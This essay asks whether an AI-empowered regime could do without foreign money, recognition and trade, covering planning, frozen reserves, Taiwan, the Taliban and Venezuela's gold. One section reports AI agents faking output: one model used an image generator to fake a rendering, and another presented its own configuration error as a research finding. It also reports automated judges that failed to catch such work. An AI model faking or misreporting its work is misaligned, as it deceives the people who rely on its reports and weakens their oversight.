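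Automation would strengthen the case for AI planning. If a robot ran a machine that was about to fail, its sensor readings would already be recorded, so planners would not need a foreman to put a hunch into words. Planners could also give every factory an AI agent that bid for inputs, which would be a faster version of the trial-and-error pricing that Lange proposed.

A planner using AI would still lack some knowledge, because it does not exist until people have to choose. A family may not know how much heating it would give up for meat until it sees both prices. A ruler who cared only about staying in power could ignore much of this knowledge and supply the army and the data centres first. Hayek's objection is therefore stronger against a regime that wants to keep its people content or keep pace with richer rivals than against one that would sacrifice everything else for a few goals.

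### False reports and fear

Planning an economy depends on accurate reports, and people who report to a dictator often have reason to lie. In 1958, during China's Great Leap Forward, officials reported a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, when the real harvest was about 200 million. The state took grain from villages based on the inflated figures, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed.

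Managers also lie to get targets that are easier to meet. If a Soviet factory could make 120 tractors and had a target of 100, its manager was better off making 102, because making 120 would have raised next year's target. Managers also asked for more materials than they needed and hoarded the surplus. A faster computer would have given the planners a precise answer based on the same false figures.

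Better measurement could help expose false reports. Luis Martínez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of light at night and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent. The study is good evidence that lying persists, but also that outsiders can detect it using satellites. A regime with meters in every factory could catch many of these lies itself.

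Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI could still make a dictator's information worse. If people hide their opinions, a system trained on what they write will repeat the official line to the ruler and make it seem objective. Democracies have elections, courts and a free press to expose such mistakes. In Australia, it took years of complaints and lawsuits to stop the Robodebt scheme, which used a crude automated calculation to demand about A$1.7 billion in welfare repayments that people did not lawfully owe. A regime that punished complaints might have kept it running.

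A ruler could replace the frightened officials with AI, which has no family to protect, but an AI manager can still produce a false report. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives an example from its tests of AI agents on real freelance projects. One project called for a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 built a crude model and used an image generator to fake a good picture.

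AI inspectors were not good at catching AI workers' bad work either. Human judges accepted 6.3 percent of GPT-5.5's projects as at least as good as a professional's, while an automated judge accepted 17.9 percent. To catch the faked bathroom, the inspector had to open and examine the 3D file, which today's agents often cannot do reliably. A ruler who relied on such inspectors would believe the plan was going much better than it was, as Mao's government did in 1958.

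### How much could a regime delegate now?

OpenAI's researchers delegate so much work to agents that the company has unusually detailed figures on it. In October 2026 the agents completed, without help, 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 percent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. Success also varied widely by type of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved writing the code to run finished models, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

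Much of what inspectors and auditors do resembles watching a system for faults, so a regime could already delegate some of their work to AI. But OpenAI's agents work alongside experts who choose their tasks and notice their failures, and a ministry that had dismissed its experts would have no one to do either.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including research planning and graphic design, and graded them as it would grade an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. The paper counts this as failure because an employee would have to find and fix the remaining mistakes. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two newer ones in the title, met the standard for an employee.

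One of the mistakes would be dangerous in a planning office. When GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models, it set their text limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An AI planner might similarly mistake a broken meter for a collapse in steel output and redirect the country's coal.

Errors also spread when one piece of work depends on another. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its AI-generated mathematics manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error undermined an argument and work that relied on it. Mathematicians can take their time checking a proof, but a factory that receives the wrong order may use up scarce material before anyone notices.

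AI agents cannot yet do routine office work reliably either. On Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, which grades agents on the changes they make to simulated companies' records, the best model scores 43 percent on personnel tasks. In the Center for AI Safety's freelance tests, Anthropic's Fable 5 matched or beat the human professional on 15.8 percent of projects in mid-2026. Less than a year earlier, the best agent had managed only 2.5 percent, so a judgement based on 2026 models may soon be out of date.

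A regime can also tolerate more errors from AI than OpenAI or Epoch AI can. If an AI tax office gets one bill in twenty wrong, the people billed wrongly suffer, but the ruler still gets the money. The ruler can tolerate far fewer errors in running a power grid, paying soldiers or rationing the last spare parts, and would need capable people to check each of those decisions.

Cost may matter more than reliability in poor states. At list prices, the agents that a typical OpenAI researcher uses cost $2,400 a day, enough to employ about 240 clerks at $200 a month (about $10 per working day). Processing forms takes far less computing than AI research, and a regime with its own chips would not pay list prices. Even so, a poor state would save little by replacing its clerks. It would gain more by using AI in place of foreign specialists, who can cost hundreds of times as much as a clerk, though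 it would still need enough trained people of its own to check the results.

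## Could it do without foreign money?

A government needs foreign money mostly to buy foreign goods. A hospital in Kabul that orders medicine from India has to pay in a currency the seller will accept, and Afghanistan gets that currency mainly from exports, loans and aid. Foreign lenders and investors also let a country invest more than its own people save. Most governments keep reserves of foreign currency and gold for years when export income falls short. They usually hold much of this money in other countries' bonds and banks, where a hostile government can freeze it.

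### Saving, investment and the current account

A country's saving is the income that its households and government do not consume. Its current account balance is its income from abroad minus its payments abroad, which for most countries is mainly exports minus imports. In every country and every year,

saving − investment = current account balance

This is true because everything a country produces or imports ends up as consumption, investment or exports:

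output + imports = consumption + investment + exports

Subtracting consumption and imports from both sides leaves saving equal to investment plus the trade balance. Interest, wages and aid from abroad add the same amount to each side.

Suppose a state produces 100, consumes 75 and saves 25, but wants to invest 35. It would use 110 in total, so it would have to import 10 more than it exports. Foreigners would have to lend it that 10, or buy that much of its land and companies. The table shows how the gap could close if they refused.

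| What happens | Consumption | Investment | Exports | Imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreigners lend 10 | 75 | 35 | 20 | 30 |
| Investment falls | 75 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Consumption falls, and home industry makes the missing goods | 65 | 35 | 20 | 20 |
| Consumption falls, and the country exports more | 65 | 35 | 30 | 30 |

Reserves worth 20 would postpone the choice for two years. After that, a ruler who insisted on the full investment would have to cut consumption by 13 percent. Even that might not be enough, because workers who lose domestic customers, such as barbers, cannot quickly switch to making transformers or anything else that foreigners want to buy. The table assumes that output stays at 100 during the change, but it would probably fall.

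Fast growth would make this easier. If output rose to 140, the same saving rate of 25 percent would pay for investment of 35 without any cut. An economy that doubled every year would reach that level in about six months, although by then its ruler would probably want to invest more.

A regime that needed no imports would need very little foreign currency. It could pay its soldiers and builders in its own money, limited only by how much its people and machines could produce. Printing money beyond that limit would raise prices. Financial independence therefore largely follows from independence in goods. The reverse isn't true, because a state with a trillion dollars can't buy an EUV machine if nobody will sell it one.

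Countries that share a currency, as Niger does with its neighbours, are an exception because they cannot print money when they need it. Old foreign debts are less of a problem. A regime that needs no new loans can stop paying, although creditors may then try to seize its property abroad.

### Who is paying for the AI build-out?

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt data-centre campus costs about $41 billion, about two thirds of it for computing equipment. If American companies complete 183 gigawatts by 2032 and start on more, they will spend about $10.3 trillion over eight years, or 3.6 percent of GDP a year. That would be a larger share than the United States spent building its railways or motorways. A later version of the paper lowered the total to nearly $9 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *AI Buildout Draws Private Credit as U.S. Investment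 Estimate Tops $10 Trillion* (2026).

Until recently the big technology companies could pay for their data centres out of earnings. Capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet rose from $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh expects it to exceed $800 billion in 2026, which for the first time would be more than their operations bring in. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, also predicts that debt will replace cash flow as the main source of funds. An earlier draft by Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outsiders will provide more than half of the $2.9 trillion these companies need for extra computing power between 2025 and 2028. Most of the borrowing, about $800 billion, would come from private credit funds, which lend directly to companies.

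AI developers have also promised to spend far more than they earn. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure, and had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Eight days later the company raised the figure to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half is due by the end of 2030 and $70.7 billion within a year, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can cancel $213.8 billion of its commitments or escape them under certain conditions, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

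Anthropic can meet these payments only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep giving it money. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and in November it planned to sell another $64 billion of shares. If a regime seized power in the United States and investors became too afraid to fund AI companies, the regime could print the money or order American banks to lend to them instead.

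But much of the money pays for foreign equipment. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates that American spending on data centres and their contents is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. He assumes that 75 percent of the recent increase in this spending went to imports, and thinks the true share could be higher. Imports account for about 90 percent of the spending on computers, 80 percent on communications equipment and only 10 percent on construction. For comparison, all American imports of goods and services equal about 14 percent of GDP.

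Imports also explain why the boom has added so little to American output. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre spending was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman ran this increase through the Federal Reserve's model of the economy and found that it had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because equipment made abroad adds to foreign output.

Foreign suppliers accept dollars because they can spend dollars almost anywhere. If those suppliers stopped selling to an American regime, it could still pay for the concrete and electricians needed to construct buildings, but it would have few new chips to put in them.

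### Which countries could pay for it themselves?

The table gives approximate saving and investment in five large economies in 2024. The last column shows what it would cost each to match the American build-out of about $1.3 trillion a year.

| Country | Saving (% of GDP) | Investment (% of GDP) | Current account (% of GDP) | Cost of matching the US build-out (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 22 | −4 | 4 |
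| China | 43 | 41 | +2 | 7 |
| Germany | 27 | 21 | +6 | 26 |
| Japan | 31 | 26 | +5 | 30 |
| India | 33 | 34 | −1 | 31 |

China could pay for a build-out of that size with about a sixth of its saving, but it can't make or buy enough good chips, and more saving would not quickly fix that. Germany and Japan save more than they invest at home, so they could manage without foreign lenders. But matching the United States would take nearly all their saving and leave almost nothing for houses, roads or other factories.

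The United States is the only one of the five that depends heavily on foreign capital. Without that capital, it could keep investing at its present rate only if households and government consumed about 5 percent less. It has already moved some investment from other uses into AI. Furman finds that private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Part of that fall is unrelated to AI, but a closed economy might pay for its data centres in a similar way, by cutting other investment.

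A poor state could not attempt anything similar. Niger's yearly output is about $20 billion, so a one-gigawatt campus would cost two years' output. But a thousand chips, enough for a basic surveillance system, need only about 1.5 megawatts. At Van Nieuwerburgh's cost per megawatt, they would cost roughly $60 million, or 0.3 percent of Niger's yearly output. Almost any government can therefore afford to use AI to stay in power, but only the United States and China save enough to keep pace.

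### Making savers lend to the state

A government that cannot borrow abroad can force its own citizens to lend to it, a practice economists call financial repression. It can cap the interest that banks pay, make banks and pension funds buy its bonds, and forbid people to move money abroad.

Rich democracies used a mild form of it for decades. After the Second World War, American and British savers often earned less interest than they lost to inflation, which gradually reduced the real value of what their governments owed them. The economists Carmen Reinhart and Belen Sbrancia estimated that this saved the two governments 3 to 4 percent of GDP a year on average between 1945 and 1980. Both economies still grew well, so savers can apparently bear a moderate loss for a long time.

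The Soviet government was harsher. It pressed workers to lend it several weeks' pay a year, and in 1957 it postponed repayment for about twenty years. It was an industrial power by then, but in the early 1930s it had paid for imported machines partly by exporting grain during a famine that killed millions. China later capped the interest on bank deposits and directed cheap loans to state companies and construction. These loans paid for excellent railways, but also for millions of flats that nobody needed.

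Argentina shows how quickly savers can turn on a government. In late 2001 the government pressed banks and pension funds to accept lower interest on its debt, and worried depositors rushed to withdraw their money. On 1 December it limited withdrawals to 250 pesos a week. President Fernando de la Rúa resigned less than three weeks later, after riots in which dozens of people died.

AI would make financial repression easier to enforce. Software could watch every bank account for attempts to move money abroad, and a ruler with automated police might survive protests like those that brought down de la Rúa. But people can also respond by saving less, working less or hoarding goods, which is harder to prevent. And if human workers still run the factories, cutting their consumption too far reduces output.

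### Frozen reserves in Russia and Afghanistan

Days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, nearly half the total. Most of that money is at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for investors. At the end of September 2026 Euroclear still held €204 billion (about $234 billion) of sanctioned Russian assets, according to RIA Novosti's *Euroclear на конец сентября хранил 204 миллиарда евро российских активов* (2026). Kommersant's *Euroclear в 2026 году получил доход €3,6 млрд от замороженных активов России* (2026) reported that Euroclear had earned €3.6 billion from them so far that year.

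The European Union has frozen the Russian assets indefinitely but has not agreed to seize them. In August 2026 some EU foreign ministers revived the idea of seizing them, while accepting that no member state should bear undue financial risk (Blackburn, *EU foreign ministers renew prospect of Russian asset seizure*, 2026). Belgium, where Euroclear is based, still needed convincing in September (Euronews, *Could an EU custodian break the long deadlock on the Russian assets?*, 2026). That month Russia's central bank challenged the EU regulation that prevents it from recovering the money, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear*, 2026).

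The freeze caused a short panic in Russia. The rouble lost about a third of its value within two weeks, and the central bank more than doubled its interest rate to 20 percent. The government ordered exporters to exchange most of their foreign earnings for roubles. By the end of April the rouble had recovered, mainly because Russia was still selling oil and gas at high prices while importing less. Its current account surplus for 2022 was about $230 billion, more than three quarters of the reserves it had lost access to. Its gold was also safe because it was stored in Russia.

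Afghanistan had no comparable income. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, the Afghan central bank had about $9 billion abroad, nearly half the country's yearly output, and $7 billion of it was in New York. The United States froze that money at once, and European governments froze most of the rest. In 2022 the US government moved $3.5 billion to a fund in Switzerland for the benefit of Afghans and kept the other $3.5 billion in New York while courts considered claims by victims of the September 11 attacks. The Swiss fund had grown to nearly $4 billion by 2025, but the Taliban had received none of it.

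Afghan banks ran short of cash, and the authorities limited withdrawals to $200 a week. Afghanistan could not print more banknotes because it had them made in Europe. The currency fell by about a third by December 2021, then steadied as the United Nations flew in cash for aid, about $1.8 billion in 2022. Afghanistan lost aid at the same time as the freeze, so nobody can say exactly how much damage the freeze did alone. But it clearly hurt Afghanistan far more than Russia's freeze hurt Russia, because Afghanistan imported several times as much as it exported.

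Neither government fell. A regime with more warning could also turn its reserves into goods before a freeze. The $7 billion that Afghanistan held in New York would have bought 175,000 of Nvidia's current chips at about $40,000 each, or large stocks of fuel, medicine and spare parts.

### Would automated factories work like oil wells?

Binder warns that full automation could make every state resemble an oil state. A government that owned the machines would not need its people to pay taxes or serve as soldiers, so it could ignore them, as many oil-rich rulers already do.

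Such a government could also do without lenders. Binder calculates that an automated economy reinvesting half its output would still double every 20 months. The ruler could spend the other half on weapons, palaces and food for the population without borrowing. The difficult period would come earlier, when the regime had to pay for the first factories before they produced anything.

Political scientists disagree about how much oil helps autocrats. Haber and Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), used data going back to 1800 and found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil began to hinder democracy only around 1980, after many governments had taken over their oil industries from foreign companies. If they are right, automated production would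 free a ruler from taxpayers only when the state controlled the factories, because a government that taxed private owners would still depend on them.

Oil states still need foreigners, though, to buy their oil and to sell them goods such as food and aircraft. Iraq earned about 95 percent of its foreign currency from oil when the United Nations banned nearly all trade with it in August 1990. Its economy collapsed and many Iraqis depended on government rations, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power until an American-led invasion in 2003. Oil income has not freed rulers from the need to borrow either. Saudi Arabia has become one of the largest government borrowers among emerging economies, because its building projects cost more than its oil brings in.

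The comparison is weaker for a state whose factories make most of what it uses, because it doesn't need foreign buyers for its food, cars and weapons. It fits better if the regime's automated industry makes only a few things, or if the regime still has to import chips. It would then need exports, and automation could make those harder to sell at a profit. If many countries had robot factories, manufactured goods would become cheap everywhere, while copper, oil and advanced chips might stay scarce. A regime that paid for foreign chips with robot-made furniture might have to export more furniture each year to buy the same number of chips.

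## Could it do without diplomatic recognition?

A regime can earn a lot from exports and still have no legal right to spend money that a foreign bank holds in its country's name. That right depends on whether the bank's home government recognizes the regime as the country's government.

Recognising a state means accepting that a territory with its own people and institutions is a country, while recognising a government means accepting that particular people may act for it. A coup usually raises doubts only about the government. When the Taliban took Kabul in 2021, other states disagreed about who could act for Afghanistan, but nobody disputed that it was still a country with debts, treaties and a seat at the United Nations.

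Governments have used two tests to decide whether to recognise a new government. The first, effective control, is whether a group runs the territory and is likely to keep doing so. ADA University's *Recognition of states and governments in international law* calls effective control the only criterion in international law. The second, lawful origin, is whether the group came to power lawfully. In 1907 Carlos Tobar, a former foreign minister of Ecuador, proposed that American states refuse to recognise governments born of coups. Mexico's foreign minister, Genaro Estrada, rejected this kind of judgement in 1930 as an insult to other countries' sovereignty. The African Union has since revived something like Tobar's rule by suspending members after coups.

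States do not consistently require a government to have come to power lawfully before they recognize it. *Whither Democratic Legitimism*, part of a debate among international lawyers, seeks to explain why no consistent practice has emerged. In Syria, for example, Ahmad al-Sharaa took power without an election after his forces overthrew the government in December 2024, and within a year he had addressed the UN General Assembly.

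Britain has not followed its own rule consistently either. In 1980 its foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, announced that it would recognise states but no longer governments, according to Hansard (1980), the record of Parliament. A later minister said in Hansard that Britain decided how to deal with unconstitutional regimes by assessing their control of the territory. Yet in 2019 Britain recognised Juan Guaidó as interim president of Venezuela, although he was an opposition leader who controlled none of the country.

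### What recognition brings

In *Who is a legitimate government in exile?*, the lawyer Stefan Talmon lists powers that a recognised government has even if it has lost all its territory. Such a government can bind the state by treaty, dispose of its assets abroad, protect its citizens, represent it in court and invite foreign troops in. The table adds other benefits and shows who can withhold each one.

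| What recognition brings | Who decides | What a ruler can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Control of state money, gold and embassies abroad | The government and courts of the country where they are | Use what the state keeps at home |
| Standing in foreign courts | Judges, often following their own government | Settle disputes privately |
| IMF funds | Members with more than half of the IMF's votes | Borrow from friendly governments |
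| A seat at the United Nations | The General Assembly, advised by a nine-member committee | Negotiate with governments one by one |
| Power to make treaties | Each treaty partner | Make informal agreements |
| Licences to buy arms and advanced technology | Each exporting government | Buy from willing governments or smugglers |

Buying arms and advanced chips depends on recognition because exporting governments often require a certificate in which the buyer's government promises not to pass the goods on. An exporter that recognises a rival government has no reason to accept the regime's signature, but other exporters may still accept it. After Myanmar's generals seized power in 2021, the ambassador of the government they had overthrown kept the country's UN seat for years. A UN investigator nevertheless found that the generals had imported at least $1 billion of weapons and related goods in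 about two years, mostly from Russia, China and Singapore.

The IMF deals with a government if members with more than half the votes recognise it or deal with it themselves, an unusually clear test that the Fund explained in April 2026. The United States has about 16.5 percent of the votes, so it cannot exclude a government alone. Together with the European Union, Britain, Japan and Canada, it has just over half.

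### Taiwan's trade without embassies

Taiwan has formal diplomatic relations with only 12 governments, according to Greater Belize Media's *Taiwan's Shrinking Circle of Allies Includes Belize* (2026). It lost China's seat at the United Nations to Beijing in 1971, and it belongs to neither the IMF nor the World Bank. Its companies nevertheless make most of the world's most advanced chips. In 2024 it exported goods worth about $475 billion, around three fifths of its GDP.

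Taiwan can trade on this scale partly because other countries have given it many of the benefits of recognition without recognising it. When the United States transferred its recognition to Beijing in 1979, Congress passed a law that let Taiwan keep its American property, sue in American courts and go on buying American weapons. In 2002 Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", a category that doesn't require recognition as a state.

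These substitutes have limits. After the Netherlands agreed in the early 1980s to sell Taiwan two submarines, China downgraded relations with the Dutch, who then promised not to sell any more. Taiwan launched its first home-built submarine only in 2023, and even that contained foreign technology. Taiwan also cannot borrow from the IMF in a crisis, which gives it good reason to keep its unusually large reserves of more than half a trillion dollars.

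Taiwan has also started to build its own institutions. In September 2026 it launched the World Alliance for Disaster Management, which its president called the first intergovernmental organisation Taiwan had led in 55 years. Huljak (2026), in *A table, not a seat*, sees in this effort both the uses and the limits of Taiwan's soft power.

Taiwan is the best evidence that a country can meet the standards of upkeep and keeping pace without diplomatic recognition, but it does so by trading more than most countries. It imports about 96 percent of its energy, and its chip plants rely on Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals. Taiwan is also a democracy isolated by pressure from China, and most of its trading partners want to maintain the relationship. An unlawful regime might face partners who want to isolate it and would not pass special laws to help it trade.

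### The Taliban's four years without recognition

The Taliban governed Afghanistan for almost four years before any country formally recognised them. Russia did so in July 2025, and in early November 2026 it was still the only one, according to Prokerala's *Taliban admin yet to gain global recognition, except from Russia* (2026).

A wide range of governments and organisations dealt with the Taliban anyway. Using the Taliban's own announcements, Zelin (2026), in *Five Years of Taliban Diplomacy*, counted 3,651 meetings with 103 countries and organisations in their first five years. The United Arab Emirates signed a memorandum for $10 billion of investment, and Kazakhstan committed $500 million to a railway, though both sums are only promises.

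European governments also wanted the Taliban's cooperation on migration. Germany accredited Taliban-appointed diplomats in 2025, partly so that it could deport Afghans, according to LCTS's *The Taliban's Foreign Policy*. Belgium gave visas to five Taliban representatives for talks on migration. Neither country recognised the Taliban. But Western countries' share of the meetings fell from about 16 percent in the first year to 5 percent in the fifth, so most of the Taliban's partners were in the region.

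A diplomat appointed by the previous government still holds Afghanistan's UN seat. Just Security's *A System Working* describes how the UN's Credentials Committee has postponed a decision every year since 2021. The writer, who serves at Afghanistan's mission in Geneva and opposes the Taliban, considers denying them the seat a major achievement. It has kept the Taliban out of the General Assembly. But the diplomats in New York have no tax revenue, and Afghanistan lost its vote in 2024 because the mission was short of money. The Taliban fund their government through taxes and customs duties.

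Russia's recognition brought the Taliban some benefits, including an agreement on military and technical cooperation in May 2026. But Russia could not release the Afghan reserves frozen in the West, because it has no authority over the banks that hold them. Zelin argues that the Taliban's deals still haven't provided enough capital, and that this is why their foreign minister has asked the United States to reopen its embassy and invest in Afghan mines.

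The Taliban met the standard of staying in power but fell far short of keeping pace. Roughly half of Afghanistan's 45 million people need humanitarian aid. Non-recognition is only part of the reason, since the country was already poor and the Taliban barred women from much of the workforce.

### Who may withdraw Venezuela's gold?

The Bank of England holds 31 tonnes of gold for Venezuela's central bank. Nicolás Maduro claimed to have won a second term as president in a 2018 election that Britain considered deeply flawed. After Britain recognised Juan Guaidó as interim president in February 2019, he appointed a central bank board to rival Maduro's. Both boards claimed the right to give instructions about the gold.

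The first question in the case was whether Britain had fully recognised Guaidó as president. The Court of Appeal thought Britain might have recognised him as the rightful president while implicitly accepting that Maduro held the powers of the office in practice. The UK Supreme Court (2021) disagreed in *"Maduro Board" of the Central Bank of Venezuela v "Guaidó Board"*. Under the "one voice principle", British judges must accept their government's statement about who is a foreign country's head of state. Maduro's control of the army, the ministries and the central bank's building therefore gave him no claim in a British court to be president.

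The UK Supreme Court sent the case back for a judge to decide what effect to give to rulings by Venezuela's highest court, which had declared Guaidó's appointments void. It added that British courts could not give effect to those rulings if their reasoning depended on Guaidó not being president. In 2022 a London court ruled for Guaidó's side, and Maduro's side said it would appeal (Hessler and Knobloch 2022, *Battle for control of Venezuelan gold continues*).

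Guaidó never got the gold either. Venezuela's opposition dissolved his interim government at the end of 2022. Britain stopped treating him as president but did not recognise Maduro, who still could not sell the gold.

American forces captured Maduro in January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over as interim president. The United States recognised Rodríguez, and in April the IMF and the World Bank (2026) resumed dealings with Venezuela after a seven-year break. This gave it access to about $4.9 billion in reserves at the IMF, though officials have released the money slowly. Rodríguez had served under Maduro and had not won a presidential election, so the government's legal claim to power had changed less than its relations with powerful countries.

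Britain moved more slowly, and in January its foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, told MPs that it still did not recognise the Venezuelan government and that this was the basis for the Bank of England's decision (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In August, Rodríguez's government and part of the opposition agreed to ask for the gold together. *Venezuela seeks return of 31 tonnes of gold worth €4bn* (Maturana, 2026) reported that the money would go into US Treasury accounts and be audited by international firms. In late October, Rodríguez was still demanding the gold's return, according to *Venezuelan leader demands Bank of England return gold* (Jamaica Observer, 2026).

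The dispute most directly affects Venezuela's ability to pay for upkeep. Earthquakes in June 2026 caused almost $20 billion of damage there, and the gold and the IMF reserves together would cover nearly half of that. Losing both did not bring Maduro down. He stayed in office for almost seven years after Britain recognised Guaidó, partly by selling gold held in Venezuela to buyers in countries such as Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

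### What would AI change?

AI might have written a better brief for Maduro's board, but the British judges would still have had to accept their government's word about who was Venezuela's president. Automated production cannot give a regime legal title to gold in London or a seat at the United Nations.

AI could help a regime pass the test of effective control. A government that watched every city with automated cameras and policed it with machines that followed its orders would probably control its territory more firmly than many juntas do. Foreign diplomats who applied the test strictly would then have a stronger reason to deal with it, even if most of its people opposed it. But AI would not make the regime's origin lawful, so governments worried about the spread of AI-assisted coups might give more weight to lawful origin than they do today.

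AI could also reduce a regime's need for the assets and loans that recognition gives it access to. If automated factories made the country's medicines, fuel and spare parts, the regime could do without disputed gold held abroad. How much this helps depends on the country. The United States keeps nearly all of its 8,100 tonnes of gold at home and does not need IMF loans. China can also do without the IMF but has more than $3 trillion in foreign reserves, much of it in securities that other governments could freeze. A poor state has less money to lose, but it may depend on a few billion dollars for food and medicine.

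For a state that imports its chips or rents its AI, recognition could become more valuable. A junta that wants a few thousand advanced chips may need an exporting government to accept its signature on a licence application. It could also lose control of digital systems abroad, as Maduro lost control of the gold. If a state kept its tax records on a foreign company's servers and the company's home government recognised a rival leader in exile, both leaders would claim to be the company's customer, and courts in the company's home country might order it to obey the exile.

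Estonia keeps copies of important state databases in Luxembourg, under a treaty that protects them much as diplomatic law protects an embassy. The copies would help a legitimate government keep operating if the country were occupied. Usurpers could seize the servers in Estonia's capital, but they could use the copies only if Luxembourg's government accepted them as Estonia's representatives. A regime could avoid this problem by moving its data and models home in advance, if it had somewhere to run them.

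### Protection from invasion

The UN Charter prohibits attacks on a state regardless of who governs it, so invading a country does not become lawful because its government is unrecognised. But a state can consent to foreign troops on its territory, and recognition affects whose consent counts. If other countries recognise a ruler's rival, the rival can invite their troops in.

President Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia lost an election in December 2016 and refused to leave. His opponent, Adama Barrow, took the oath of office at the Gambian embassy in Senegal the next month and asked for help. West African troops crossed the border that day, and Jammeh went into exile two days later. The head of the Gambian army had said that his soldiers would not fight the foreign force. A ruler with an automated army might not have faced that refusal, though a country as small as the Gambia could hardly build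 one that would defeat its neighbours.

A recognised government can invite foreign help against rebels and still fail to defeat them. Yemen's recognised president asked for help against the Houthi rebels in 2015, but seven years of air strikes by a Saudi-led coalition did not drive them from the capital.

Maduro's capture suggests that non-recognition can also weaken other countries' objections to the use of force. In the UK government's *PM statement on Venezuela* (2026), Prime Minister Keir Starmer reaffirmed his support for international law that day but said "we shed no tears" about the end of the regime. Parallel Parliament records Cooper reminding a critical MP that Britain had not recognised Maduro as head of state. But Britain might have been just as cautious about criticising its closest ally if it had recognised him. Recognition can also matter after a capture. American courts refused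 immunity to Panama's Manuel Noriega, whom American troops seized in 1990, partly because the United States had never recognised him as head of state.

Large countries have less to fear from being unrecognised. The People's Republic of China spent its first 22 years outside the United Nations, and the United States recognised it only in 1979. But China had tested an atomic bomb in 1964, which did much more to deter invasion than UN membership would have. An AI-empowered regime in a nuclear-armed state would have the same protection from the start. For a small state, recognition might be one of the few protections available, especially if its enemies had more advanced AI.

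### Acceptance at home

Traditionally, international law leaves the legitimacy of a government to its own people, as ESIL's *National and International Legitimacy of Governments* explains. But foreign acceptance can affect how those people see their government. *Afghanistan's Taliban 'Here To Stay' As It Gains De Facto International Acceptance* argues that a mediated ceasefire with Pakistan raised the Taliban's standing at home and abroad. Fighting a foreign enemy probably helped too, so it is hard to say how much the diplomacy mattered.

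Recognition of a rival can be more dangerous, because it gives discontented soldiers and officials someone else to obey. The United States tried to exploit this in Venezuela. American officials called on troops to rebel in 2019, according to Phenomenal World (2026), but most of the army stayed loyal to Maduro. His officers had reasons to stay, including the money many made under his rule.

If machines replaced those officers, foreign recognition of a rival might have even less effect, since machines have no pay or pension to lose. But that depends on what their developers trained them to do. A developer could train an AI system to obey only a country's lawful government, which the system would then need some way to identify. A ruler could retrain the system to ignore foreign opinion, but if it was rented from abroad, it could stop taking the ruler's orders when its developer's government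 recognised someone else.

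## Would a regime able to stop trading fall behind or pull ahead?

Economists normally expect a country that stops trading to end up poorer than one that keeps trading. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that full automation could reverse this for the largest economies. A country or bloc with more than half of the world's output might lose a good deal by ending trade, then recover and pull far ahead of everyone else. Davidson calls the post speculative and tentative, and it covers only economics, not whether other countries would attack.

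### Why a larger economy might grow faster

When countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. If American output is eight times British output and both double every 30 years, it is still eight times as large a century later. Davidson expects growth to speed up once machines can do all the work, because an economy could then turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output. Most economists do not expect such an acceleration, as he acknowledges. If it happened, and if countries neither traded nor copied each other, the larger economy would grow faster. Davidson uses this equation for each country:

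Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is the country's output at the start, t is the number of periods that have passed, and k is a constant. The growth rate equals k times current output. If k is 0.001, a bloc with an output of 60 starts out growing at 6 percent a period, and a bloc with an output of 40 starts at 4 percent. When the first bloc's output has doubled to 120, it is growing at 12 percent a period.

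| Periods | Bloc that starts at 60 | Bloc that starts at 40 | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The equation gives the larger bloc infinite output shortly before period 17, so it can apply only until growth reaches physical limits. Output would also have to be doubling every couple of years before one bloc could dwarf the other.

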